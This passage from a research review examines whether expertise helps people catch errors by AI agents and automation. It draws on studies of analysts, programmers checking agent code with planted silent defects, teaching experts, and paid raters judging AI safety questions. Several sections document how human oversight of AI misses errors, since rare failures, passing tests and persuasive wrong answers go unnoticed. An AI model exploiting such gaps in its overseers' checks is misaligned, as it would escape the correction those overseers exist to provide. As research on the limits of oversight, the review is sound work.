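The analysts' range of skill was also narrow, since all had passed a test on causal inference and 65% had either a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience. The trial is good evidence that trained analysts defer to an agent on open questions, but it included no beginners, so it can't show whether trained analysts defer less than untrained people would.

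### Eleven analysts without the agent

Eleven of the 61 analysts recruited chose to work without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses contained serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The analyses done without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65 for those done with the agent.

Those percentages correspond to 6 of 11 analyses and 3 of 50. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p ≈ 0.0005 on Fisher's exact test), but the samples are too small to establish its size. The 95% confidence interval for the 55% runs from about 23% to 83%. A bigger problem is that the analysts chose whether to use the agent. Those who declined may have differed in skill or in how much effort they meant to put in, and the comparison cannot separate these differences from the agent's effect.

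If the agent did prevent most of those flaws, telling analysts to distrust it in general could do more harm than good. The researchers suggest that an agent should present the best case for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. But 新智元 reports that about 60% of analysts who had already taken a side changed it when the agent disagreed, which gives some reason to doubt that asking first would help.

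### Programmers and code that passes its checks

To test whether experts detect an agent's failures, researchers need work with known errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks that participants had to run in another two. In the last two, the code passed those checks but had what the researchers called a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the written requirements. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions.

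In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate rose with how participants rated their own Python skills.

| Self-rated skill in Python | People | Silent defects fixed |
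|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The trend was statistically significant (p = 0.041), although the top and bottom groups had only 13 people between them. In this experiment, domain expertise helped people catch the agent's errors. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference, much as having used decision-support tools gave clinicians no clear protection. However, the agent was built for the experiment, so nobody had learned its particular weaknesses.

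The table counts repairs, so a beginner who noticed a defect but could not fix it scored the same as one who noticed nothing. This probably affects the result only slightly, because there were just four such cases across all skill levels.

Most of the defects that survived did so because nobody ran a test that could expose them. Participants checked something specific to the task's requirements in 40 of the 71 cases. The check exposed the defect in 35 of those, and participants recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted check. In most of the remaining cases, they ran only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code.

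Expertise may matter earlier in the checking process for programmers than it did in the experiments with gauges or X-rays. An operator in AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation, had a fixed set of readings to open, and a radiologist has the image, but a programmer has to think of a test, which requires some idea of what could be wrong. Programming skill may therefore help people check output as well as recognise a bad result, though the study did not report how far each skill group got in that process.

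Participants were usually confident in the code even when they had left a silent defect in place. In 34 of the 43 such cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. But in AutoCAMS, one early failure still improved checking after 20 correct diagnoses. The contrast may not be real, because only six people encountered those 11 defects, and some tasks were much harder than others.

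Professionals with more expertise also tend to check AI output more closely. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more of the test completed more of it but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The data-science experts more often divided the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less, so judging the two groups by how much they completed would have favored the less careful one.

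Experienced professionals are still tempted to take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The silent defects were the kind of error that developers miss when they make this assumption about tests.

### Planted errors in reviews of teaching videos

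Reviewers often check a judgement rather than a program, so they cannot run a test to see whether it is correct. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, to rate 12 teaching videos. The participants scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, first on their own and then after seeing an AI system's scores and reasons. In the second round, they also rated how far they agreed with each AI score and could revise their own.

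The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They discarded doubtful cases, leaving 26 planted errors that a reviewer could verify from the video. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

An expert caught an error, by the researchers' definition, by giving it an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores. In the terms of signal detection theory,

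d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) ≈ −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.1

They could clearly tell wrong scores from correct ones, though far from perfectly. They caught larger errors more often, detecting 29% of scores that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. They also caught unjustified praise somewhat more often than unjustified criticism (51% against 40%).

The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. But a reviewer who has already given a sound rating should keep it after seeing a wrong AI score, so a low revision rate on the planted errors is mostly desirable.

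The gap between noticing and acting is easier to see where the AI was right. The experts' first ratings differed from the reference score by 0.87 points on average, compared with 0.55 for the AI's original scores, so the experts could have improved their ratings by using the AI's. They tended to agree with its correct scores, yet usually kept their own. A reviewer who gave a video a 4 may find the AI's 3 equally reasonable, and changing a rating takes effort when nobody requires it. Some of the experts' caution may also have been justified, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, which probably made the AI look more accurate than it was.

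Because the experts had made their own ratings first, the errors they missed also did less harm. With 12 experts and 26 planted errors, there were 312 chances to catch one, and the experts missed about 175 of them. They revised about 66 ratings on those items, and by the researchers' count 17% of the revisions, or about 11, moved towards the planted score and away from the right one. If the AI's scores had stood unless an expert objected, all of the roughly 175 missed errors would have gone through. The harm from poor detection therefore depends heavily on whether the expert's rating or the AI's is the default.

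The experiment had no novices, so it does not show whether teaching experience improved detection. It does suggest that teaching experience does not always enable reviewers to catch errors in subject matter. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the subject knowledge to judge it. If the AI had made that mistake, this panel would probably have missed it. The 44% may also be too high because planted errors affected about a quarter of the scores, far more than in a system a school would buy.

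### Paid raters with and without AI help

The teaching experts formed their own opinions before they saw the AI's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) compared people who answered questions alone with people who had AI help from the start. Sampura Research led the project, with co-authors at Stanford University, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. The 416 participants gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions were typical of AI oversight work, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying.

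These participants were not professional analysts. They came from a pool of workers for AI tasks on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and received $15 for about an hour. The researchers' instructions for a program that assigned questions to people or to AI described the raters as lay people without domain expertise. The researchers reported results by task and type of help, not by the raters' knowledge, so the study offers no evidence on whether expertise protects people.

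Three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer was scored. On questions that Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had answered wrongly, people without AI help were right 36.7% of the time. People who chose from up to three candidate answers written by Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. In a second kind of help, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and suggested answers to the parts where its confidence was high. On questions Gemini had answered wrongly, people were right 21.8% of the time with this help and 36.2% without it.

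The 36.7% measures how well people working alone did on questions that were hard for Sonnet. It is not strictly a rate of catching errors, because these people never saw Sonnet's answers.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because help raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the questions that Sonnet had answered correctly. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of questions, so the net change was

0.347 × (−16.1) + 0.653 × 7.3 ≈ −0.8 points

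An organisation that employed people to correct the model's mistakes would have lost over 40% of the corrections they could have made. If it tracked only overall accuracy, it would see a drop from 62.5% to 61.7% and might conclude that the help did no harm.

People often missed the correct answer even when it was on the screen. In the lie-detection questions, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. The candidates appeared in random order without the model's confidence, so people were not simply following Sonnet's ranking. They were probably convinced by the same wrong answers that Sonnet ranked first.

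The comparison has two serious weaknesses. The researchers collected each condition as a separate study and have no record that they assigned people at random, so they call the differences observational. On some factual questions, they also measured Sonnet's accuracy with web search, while the version that helped people had no search. Weaker advice may account for much of the 26.3-point drop in accuracy with the candidate answers on one set of factual questions.

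### Experienced users of coding agents at work

Outside the laboratory, people can choose how closely to supervise an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises usage data from Anthropic. As users come to trust the agent, they let it do more by itself but also interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. Experienced users therefore seem to keep paying attention, but move from approving each step to stepping in when they see a reason to.

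More interruptions do not necessarily mean better detection. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it starts, but a user who lets the agent run can only stop it by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise with autonomy even if users became no better at noticing mistakes. People whom the agent served badly may also have given up on it early, leaving the long-term users more skilled on average. Experience here means familiarity with the agent, which made no detectable difference to how many silent defects programmers fixed.

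A later report by Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. Logs can show when users stepped in, but even with this many sessions, someone has to check the finished work to find the errors users missed.

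## How studies decide who is an expert

The experts in these experiments include pilots with about 440 flight hours, the six best scorers among 50 mammogram readers, and programmers who called their own Python skills advanced. Each was a reasonable choice, but years of work, licences, self-ratings and test scores identify different people as experts. If the experts in an experiment are hardly better at the task than the comparison group, the experiment can't show whether expertise helps people detect automation failures.

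Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, used one of the loosest definitions. They studied how 455 online participants responded to AI advice on personal finance, and counted the quarter who rated their own financial skill highest as experts, whether or not they worked in finance. The researchers state that they use "expert" as shorthand for perceived expertise. All the AI's advice was sound, so there were no automation failures to detect, but the study has unusually full data on how self-rated experts differ from the other participants.

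| Study | Who counted as expert | Basis | Less expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues (1998) | Pilots with about 440 hours | Flying experience | Non-pilots |
| Mosier and colleagues | Professional pilots | Occupation | None outside the profession |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | Fully qualified controllers | Qualification | None |
| Povyakalo and colleagues | Six of 50 mammogram readers | Unaided test score | The other 44 |
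| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists with about a decade of mammography | Time in the work | Radiologists with about a year or less |
| Kim and colleagues | Certified neuroradiologists | Training and certificate | Trainees and general radiologists |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Physicians past their residency | Career stage | Residents and students |
| Vinas and colleagues | Doctors on an online panel | Claimed occupation | None |
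| Herdagdelen and colleagues | Causal-inference analysts | Entry test, credentials and self-rating | None |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | "Advanced" programmers | Self-rated skill | Intermediates and beginners |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | 115 people with high self-ratings | Self-rated skill | The other 340 |

Four of these experiments had no comparison group with less expertise, so they can show that experts make mistakes, but not whether they make fewer than other people. Sources also describe the same participants differently. The 50 analysts who worked with a coding agent are "practitioners" in the paper by Herdagdelen and colleagues, "professional analysts" in Anthropic's summary and "top experts" in the headline of 新智元's article.

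### Years, hours and caseload

Time in a job is easy to record and often easy to verify, but it doesn't show what the person did. An airline pilot can log 10,000 hours with the autopilot on for most of them. Counting years also assumes that people keep improving, and evidence from medicine casts doubt on that.

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, reviewed 62 comparisons between doctors' years in practice and measures such as medical knowledge, adherence to guidelines and patients' outcomes. In 32 of them, doctors with more years did worse on every measure. In another 13, they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. Performance rose with experience in only two comparisons, and rose and then fell in two more.

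Most such studies compare older and younger doctors at one point in time. The older doctors trained when different treatments were recommended, so they would be expected to know less about current guidelines, even if practice does not make doctors worse. The ability to recognise a tumour on an X-ray probably goes out of date more slowly. The review is therefore stronger evidence against using years of practice to measure general medical competence than against using years of reading images to measure skill at reading them.

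Recent caseload may be a better measure of expertise than years of experience. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) found that 10.8% of patients died within 30 days when their doctor was under 40, compared with 12.1% when the doctor was 60 or older, after adjusting for differences between the patients. Among doctors who treated many patients, death rates did not differ by the doctor's age. Buist and colleagues (2011) similarly found that US radiologists who read more mammograms a year raised fewer false alarms while finding a similar share of cancers. Both results fit the Task Battery finding that pilots' recent hours in command predicted their performance on the gauges better than their total hours did.

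Caseload is also an imperfect measure of expertise, since doctors may be busy because they were good to begin with. It also doesn't show whether doctors learn how their cases turned out. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year but never learns which of the women had cancer has fewer chances to improve than one who reads 2,000 and finds out.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested whether experience predicts how AI assistance affects a radiologist's performance. They studied 140 radiologists across 15 chest X-ray tasks. None of years of experience, subspecialty or familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted the effect. Radiologists who scored poorly without AI did not consistently gain more than the others. Whether the AI was right mattered much more, since its errors made radiologists perform worse.

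The brain-scan experiment that Kim and colleagues published a year later seems to contradict this, because false AI marks swayed trainees but did not change the neuroradiologists' total. But the trainees had at most a year's experience in radiology, whereas Yu and colleagues studied radiologists. Kim and colleagues also looked at what happened when the AI was wrong, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of AI assistance, which combines the harm from wrong outputs with the benefit from correct ones.

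That combination can hide large differences between people. Take the simple model used earlier for the mammogram experiment, in which a reader is right in a share u of cases alone and adopts the AI's answer with probability f, whether or not it is correct. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, then

net effect = a × (1 − u) × f − (1 − a) × u × f = f × (a − u)

Suppose that two radiologists and the AI are each right 75% of the time, and that one radiologist adopts the AI's answer in 60% of cases and the other in 20%. The AI has no net effect on either radiologist's overall accuracy, but on the cases it gets wrong, the first radiologist's accuracy falls from 75% to 30% and the second's only to 60%. A study of the net effect would find no difference between them. The result from Yu and colleagues is therefore strong evidence against using years of experience to predict who will benefit from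 AI, but weaker evidence about who will catch its errors.

### Degrees, licences and rank

A licence is more trustworthy than what people say about themselves because an employer or researcher can check it. It shows that its holder met a minimum standard on a particular date, but not how the holder compares with other licence holders or how their skills have changed since.

The brain-scan study shows that certification can be a rough measure of experience. Certification in neuroradiology separated its "very" experienced readers from its "moderately" experienced ones. One moderately experienced reader had three years' experience in that specialty, while the very experienced group included one reader with four years and the most senior reader, with 14.

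Rank is also an imperfect measure because hospitals and airlines promote people for reasons besides skill at the task, such as reliability or an ability to manage others. It is rarely specific enough, either. For example, the "experienced" physicians who listened to heart sounds came from many specialties.

Combining credentials can make them less informative. In the coding-agent trial, the figure for analysts with a degree or long experience covers both recent graduates who have never held a job and veterans who have no degree, although the agent might influence these two groups quite differently.

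### What people say about their own skill

Asking people to rate their own expertise takes seconds, and sometimes no other measure is available. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, examined 20 comparisons of doctors' self-ratings with outside assessments. Thirteen showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one. Several studies found that self-assessments were least accurate among the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones.

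Across many fields, Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, put the average correlation between self-rated and measured ability at about 0.29. If both follow a bell curve, the chance that someone who rates themselves above the median is really above it is

1/2 + arcsin(0.29) / π ≈ 0.59

Sorting people by self-rating is only a little more accurate than flipping a coin. Self-ratings are more accurate when the skill is specific and people get clear feedback on it. Programming is such a skill, since code either runs or doesn't, which may be why self-rated Python skill predicted who fixed a coding agent's silent defects.

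Personal finance gives much less feedback. Wolczynski and colleagues asked participants how well three statements described them, such as "I find it easy to understand financial information". Those who averaged above 3.67 out of 5 counted as experts. Everyone then made eight decisions, each with two good options, usually out of five, and rated their confidence before seeing any advice. Across all eight decisions, the self-rated experts were much more confident than the others (73 out of 100, compared with 52) but barely more accurate (73%, compared with 70%). The gap in accuracy was wider on the last two decisions (68%, compared with 60%).

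The self-rated experts' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, so they were not obviously overconfident. The other participants were underconfident. Self-ratings in this experiment mostly separated people who trusted their judgement from people who did not, and this difference affected how they used advice. When the AI advised on every decision, the self-rated experts switched to its recommendation 38% of the time at the end of the session, compared with 73% for the others. The two groups were nearly equal in skill, so a researcher who saw only those two figures could wrongly conclude that experts evaluate advice more critically.

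Wolczynski and colleagues also replaced self-rating with accuracy, which did not predict how people responded to the experiment's main treatment. They conclude that belief in one's own competence matters rather than competence itself. Their data do not support so strong a conclusion, because they measured accuracy on only six decisions, or two in another version, and the 95% confidence interval is wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction.

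Occupation is also self-reported. Vinas and colleagues recruited their physicians through Prolific, using its filter for profession. They then asked participants whether they worked in healthcare and whether they worked as a doctor. In the first experiment, all 120 people said yes to both. Their answers were consistent, but anyone who had falsely claimed to be a doctor to get into the study would also have said yes.

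A few false claims matter more when the profession is rare. Chandler and Paolacci (2017) made this point in *Lie for a Dime*, a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another platform for paid online work. If one panel member in 200 is a doctor and one in 200 of the rest falsely claims to be, about half of the "doctors" are impostors, even though more than 99% of the panel told the truth.

Prolific's members usually fill in their profiles before they know which studies will want them, so they have less reason to lie. The reported ages and careers are also plausible. Participants in the first experiment's final sample averaged 38.6 years of age and 13.1 years of experience, which implies that they started work at about 25. But the study's main finding was that physicians made the same mistakes as lay people, and a sample with many lay people posing as physicians would produce that finding however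 well the real physicians did. The researchers could not check licences because they collected no identifying data. A few questions that only a doctor could answer quickly would have preserved anonymity and removed most of the doubt.

### Tests of unaided performance and knowledge

Unaided accuracy is the most direct measure of domain expertise, because it shows how well people do the task that the automation is helping with. It requires cases with known answers, and it is only as good as the number of cases. If a person is right in a share p of all such cases, the typical error in a score based on n of them is

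√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For someone who is right 75% of the time, the typical error in a test score is 18 percentage points with six cases, 10 with 20 cases and 4 with 100. If one reader is right 75% of the time and another 85%, the weaker reader would score higher about one time in five on a test of 20 cases, and about 4% of the time on a test of 100.

This kind of noise also means that luck may explain part of why the best mammogram readers did worse with the computer. Measuring their skill on a separate set of cases would have avoided the problem.

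A test can also measure the wrong skill. Finding a tumour on a film chosen for a test is different from noticing one among hundreds of healthy films late in the day. Tests taken without an automated aid measure whether people recognise what they see, but they are a much poorer measure of how often people would check an aid that is nearly always right.

Knowledge quizzes are quicker, but they measure facts that people can state. The analysts who worked with the coding agent had to pass a quiz on causal inference, and, according to 新智元, all were proficient in Python or R, the languages used for the work. Such a quiz screens out people who can't do the job. It could help explain differences among those who passed only if the researchers kept the scores and the questions were hard enough to produce a range of them. The two-question AI quiz in the aircraft survey was too hard to produce a useful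 range.

### Judging the judge by consistency

Some expert work, such as the analysts' choices of method, has no answer key. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise*, proposed a measure for such cases. An expert should see differences between cases that differ, and should give the same case the same rating when it comes round again. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, named partly after the statistician William Cochran, whose earlier work suggested the ratio, divides the first quality by the lack of the second:

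CWS = spread of ratings across different cases / spread of ratings across repeats of one case

Two radiologists, each with 15 years' experience, might rate how suspicious the same set of scans looks on a scale from 1 to 20. They would see every scan several times without being told about the repeats. The spread of their ratings here is the variance, or average squared distance from the mean.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
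|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 15 | 15 |
| Variance across different scans | 12 | 12 |
| Average variance across repeats of one scan | 3 | 8 |
| CWS | 12 / 3 = 4 | 12 / 8 = 1.5 |

A study that judged expertise by years of experience would treat them as equals. Their ratings also spread equally widely across the scale, so a single round of ratings would not distinguish them. Their repeat ratings of the same scans show that much of the variation in B's ratings is unrelated to differences between the scans. Someone who rated at random would score about 1 on the index, because their ratings would vary as much for one scan as across all of them. B's score is not far above 1. The index has no cutoff for expertise, and it can only be used to compare people who rated the same cases on the same scale.

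A consistent judge can still be wrong. A radiologist who rated every scan by its overall brightness would distinguish between scans and give the same scan nearly the same rating each time, and so would score very well on the index while missing tumours. Weiss and Shanteau therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. Where the right answers are known, accuracy is the better measure, and the index is useful mainly as a supplement.

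Researchers who study automation would also have to calculate the score from unaided work. Most diagnostic programs give the same output for the same scan, so a person who copied the program would be perfectly consistent and get an infinite score. Long tasks are also hard to repeat. A radiologist may not recognise a scan from last month, but an analyst would remember a 65-minute analysis of a farming cooperative.

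### How the grouping can create or hide an effect

Even a good measure can mislead if researchers divide people badly, and the finance study shows the effect a cut-off can have. In its main treatment, AI abstention, the AI withheld advice on two of the eight decisions and displayed "No advice available". The researchers tested whether this made people more willing to accept the advice they did get, and whether the effect differed for self-rated experts. They checked their result by repeating the analysis with five different definitions of an expert.

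The ratio in the table is the factor by which abstention raised the odds of acceptance for experts, divided by the same factor for other people, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios and intervals are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Average self-rating needed to count as an expert | Experts, of 455 | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3.00 | 219 | 1.3 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
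| Above 3.33 | 174 | 1.9 | 0.9 to 4.0 |
| Above 3.67 (the main analysis) | 115 | 2.8 | 1.2 to 6.7 |
| Above 4.00 | 52 | 3.7 | 1.0 to 13 |
| Above 4.33 | 30 | 8.0 | 1.2 to 51 |

If the researchers had divided people near the middle, as many studies do, they would have reported no significant difference. Their cut-off is the lowest of the five at which the difference is significant. The effect was also significant on the full scale, without any cut-off (p = 0.032), so the cut-off did not create the result, but it greatly affected how large the result looked. Wolczynski and colleagues take the rising ratios as a sign that the effect appears only in people who think of themselves as truly expert. They may be right, but the intervals overlap so much that chance could easily produce the same pattern.

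Effects of skill are usually harder to detect when a study's participants are similarly skilled. Suppose skill and resistance to wrong advice have a correlation of 0.5 among everyone who might do a job. If a study admits only people who pass a test, and their skill varies half as much, the correlation within the study falls to about 0.28. Researchers would need about 29 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the first correlation and about 100 to detect the second. The coding-agent trial had this problem because all its analysts had passed a test.

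The finance study instead widened the range of expertise in its sample. Besides 400 people from the general panel, its researchers recruited 100 who had a trading account and made or shared their household's financial decisions, and 100 who had little or no part in such decisions. This makes a difference between the extremes easier to detect, but people in the sample differ more than people usually do.

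Age can bias the comparison in either direction. When people enter a profession at about the same age, their age and experience increase together, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate the two. If practice improves detection while age slows it, a study may find that experience makes no difference even though practice helps. In the brain-scan study, the trainees were aged 26 to 30, the middle group 31 to 40 and the most experienced group 36 to 50. All three trainees were women and all three neuroradiologists were men. This probably did not affect the result, but other differences can easily coincide with experience when groups are so small.

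Having only three readers per level also limits what any statistical test can establish. There are 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three. Even if every trainee followed the false marks more than every neuroradiologist did, a result that extreme in either direction would occur by chance in 2 of those 20 divisions, so p could not be lower than 0.10. Kim and colleagues reported much smaller values, such as p = 0.002 for the change in the trainees' ratings, because they used the 360 readings as their sample. Those tests show that the AI swayed these three trainees, but they can't show that trainees in general are easier to sway than neuroradiologists.

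The study also tested each group separately and found a significant change among the trainees but not among the neuroradiologists. This is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than it appears, because only one group's change may reach significance even when the two groups barely differ. Comparing the size of the change between groups would have tested for a difference directly.

### What a sound study would record

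Since every measure leaves something out, researchers would do best to record several separately and see which of them predicts detection. For an experiment with radiologists, that would mean collecting:

- years in the specialty, age, and the number of similar images read in the past year;
- qualifications, checked against a public register where anonymity allows;
- experience with the particular AI system, including any failures the reader has seen;
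- self-rated skill, recorded before the experiment so that the session cannot colour it;
- unaided accuracy on a separate set of images, with misses and false alarms counted separately and some images repeated to measure consistency.

The analysis would use each measure as a continuous scale where possible. If the researchers needed groups, they would fix the cut-offs before seeing any results and report how the results change with other cut-offs. They would also base the sample size on the number of readers rather than the number of readings. Suppose wrong advice lowers trainees' accuracy by 15 points more than neuroradiologists', and individual readers' losses typically vary by 15 points around their group's average. Detecting that gap with 80% power would require about 17 people in each group.

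Few teams have time to give participants a long unaided test before the experiment. The neuroradiologists in the brain-scan study took about two and a half minutes per scan without AI, so a test of 100 scans would take each of them more than four hours. A test of 20 scans would take about 50 minutes and give a rough score. If years in the job predict skill as poorly as the medical reviews suggest, that score would still separate strong readers from weak ones better than a question about experience.

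## Why experience protects against some failures and not others

An employer who knew exactly how skilled people were still could not predict how many automation failures they would detect, because a skilled person may not look. A simple model separates looking from recognising:

chance of detection = chance of checking × chance of recognising the error once checked

Suppose that a novice checks half of a system's outputs and recognises 60% of the errors among them, while an expert recognises 90%.

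| | Checks | Recognises | Detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Expert who checks as often | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Expert who checks less | 33% | 90% | 30% |

At these recognition rates, an expert who checks two-thirds as often as the novice (60 / 90) detects just as many failures, and one who checks even less often detects fewer.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that checks are random, since experts may know which outputs to check. Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong, and the expert checks 80% of those but only 31% of the correct ones. The expert still checks about a third of all outputs but detects 72% of the errors. The model also leaves out false alarms and represents a check as a single act, although programmers had to think of a test first and some AutoCAMS operators looked at readings without taking them in. It is still useful for asking whether something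 makes experts check less or recognise fewer errors when they do check.

### When the task is the expert's own

Knowledge should help people recognise errors mainly in the kind of work they know. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found a pattern consistent with this in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, which covered about 40 studies of people who used AI to analyse data or make decisions. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not. In all four that did not, domain experts did a task that matched their own work.

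Most of the studies that found the bias tested people outside their field. Five used workers from Mechanical Turk, who judged questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave people with relevant training, such as medical students, a task that was not part of their work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Only three tested experts on their own kind of task, and the bias they found was much weaker. (These groups add up to ten studies rather than nine, apparently because of a counting error.)

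Ziadeh and Knoche attribute much of the pattern to motivation. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to check, however much they know. Most of the studies that found the bias also asked for predictions, which are harder to judge than facts about the present. Experts are also expensive to recruit, so studies of them tend to be small and can easily miss a bias that exists.

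The pilots resisted wrong advice better in familiar icing than in unfamiliar icing. Their motivation was presumably the same in both, so this is better evidence that knowledge itself matters. But experts can still make errors on tasks that match their experience, as did the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine and the veteran radiologists who accepted wrong mammogram categories.

Experts may be particularly vulnerable just outside their field. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that they do worse than novices on problems that look like their usual ones but have different causes. A novice finds such a problem strange and proceeds carefully, while an expert sees a familiar pattern and feels no need to check. The paper reports no new experiments, so this remains a hypothesis. Errors at the edge of a field can also come from ignorance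 rather than misplaced confidence. For example, one of the teachers who had accepted a wrong account of cell division said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

### Rare failures

People often miss rare targets even when they know that one might appear, as Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) note in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of 14 papers. Signal detection theory offers one explanation. When failures are rare, most outputs that look suspicious are correct, so a person who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should demand stronger evidence before rejecting one. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the best threshold is

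threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the threshold is measured in standard deviations above the suspicion an average correct output raises. The table shows the share of errors that two people would reject if they examined every output and used this threshold.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Novice (d′ = 2) | Expert (d′ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 93% |
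| 1 in 100 | 10% | 49% |

Both people miss far more errors when errors are rare, though neither has become less attentive or less able. The expert's lead also grows, from 9 points to 39, so on this account rarity makes skill more valuable. The calculation assumes that a missed failure is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss were 50 times worse, the novice should reject about 74% of the rare errors and the expert about 90%.

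Rarity could still remove the expert's advantage by reducing how often they check. A standard way to estimate the risk from a clean record is Laplace's rule of succession. After n correct outputs and no failures, it puts the chance that the next output is wrong at

1 / (n + 2)

In the earlier example of a 5-second check, checking was worthwhile only if more than one output in 180 was wrong. A newcomer who has seen 50 correct outputs would estimate the risk at 1 in 52 and keep checking. A veteran who has seen 10,000 would estimate it at 1 in 10,002 and stop. The veteran has the better estimate as long as the system stays the same, but a changed drug code or a loose antenna cable can suddenly make a long record useless for estimating the risk.

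The same experience can therefore make people better at recognising errors but less inclined to look for them. Evidence that it makes them less inclined to look is mixed. The 1998 finding that more experienced pilots missed more silent failures is consistent with this effect, although age could also explain it. In AutoCAMS, however, operators who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row were no more likely to follow a wrong one than those who had seen five. Twenty is few compared with the number of outputs an operator sees over a career, and no experiment has varied exposure over years.

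### Looking for something else

Experts can look straight at something and miss it because they are searching for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five CT scans, each a stack of 100 to 500 images, for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last scan contained an inserted picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of reading errors, the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images containing the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those who missed it had looked directly at it. The gorilla was dark, unlike the bright nodules they were looking for.

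Expertise may still help against such lapses, despite this result. Hults and colleagues report that all 25 people without medical training missed the gorilla, so the radiologists did slightly better, though the difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.05 on Fisher's exact test). A gorilla is also irrelevant to a patient's health, and radiologists might be better at noticing something that matters.

*The invisible breast cancer* (2021) tested this with a 9.1-centimetre breast mass. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 66% of them failed to report the mass in the last scan. In a follow-up with 30 radiologists who were looking for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. Nearly all radiologists could evidently recognise the mass, but whether they did depended on what they were searching for. However, the follow-up was easier than everyday reading because the researchers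 gave participants a list of things they might find.

Experience did not predict which radiologists missed the mass. But everyone in the study was a trained radiologist, so the study could show only whether more experience helped people who already had a lot of it. Other studies in the review by Hults and colleagues compared people with larger differences in training.

| What people could have noticed | Less experienced who noticed | More experienced who noticed |
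|---|---|---|
| A gun on a car's dashboard | 42% of police trainees | 67% of experienced officers |
| A disconnected oxygen supply | 20% of people with basic or no resuscitation training | 30% of resuscitation experts |
| A leaking catheter during surgery | 39% of medical students | 23% of anaesthetists |
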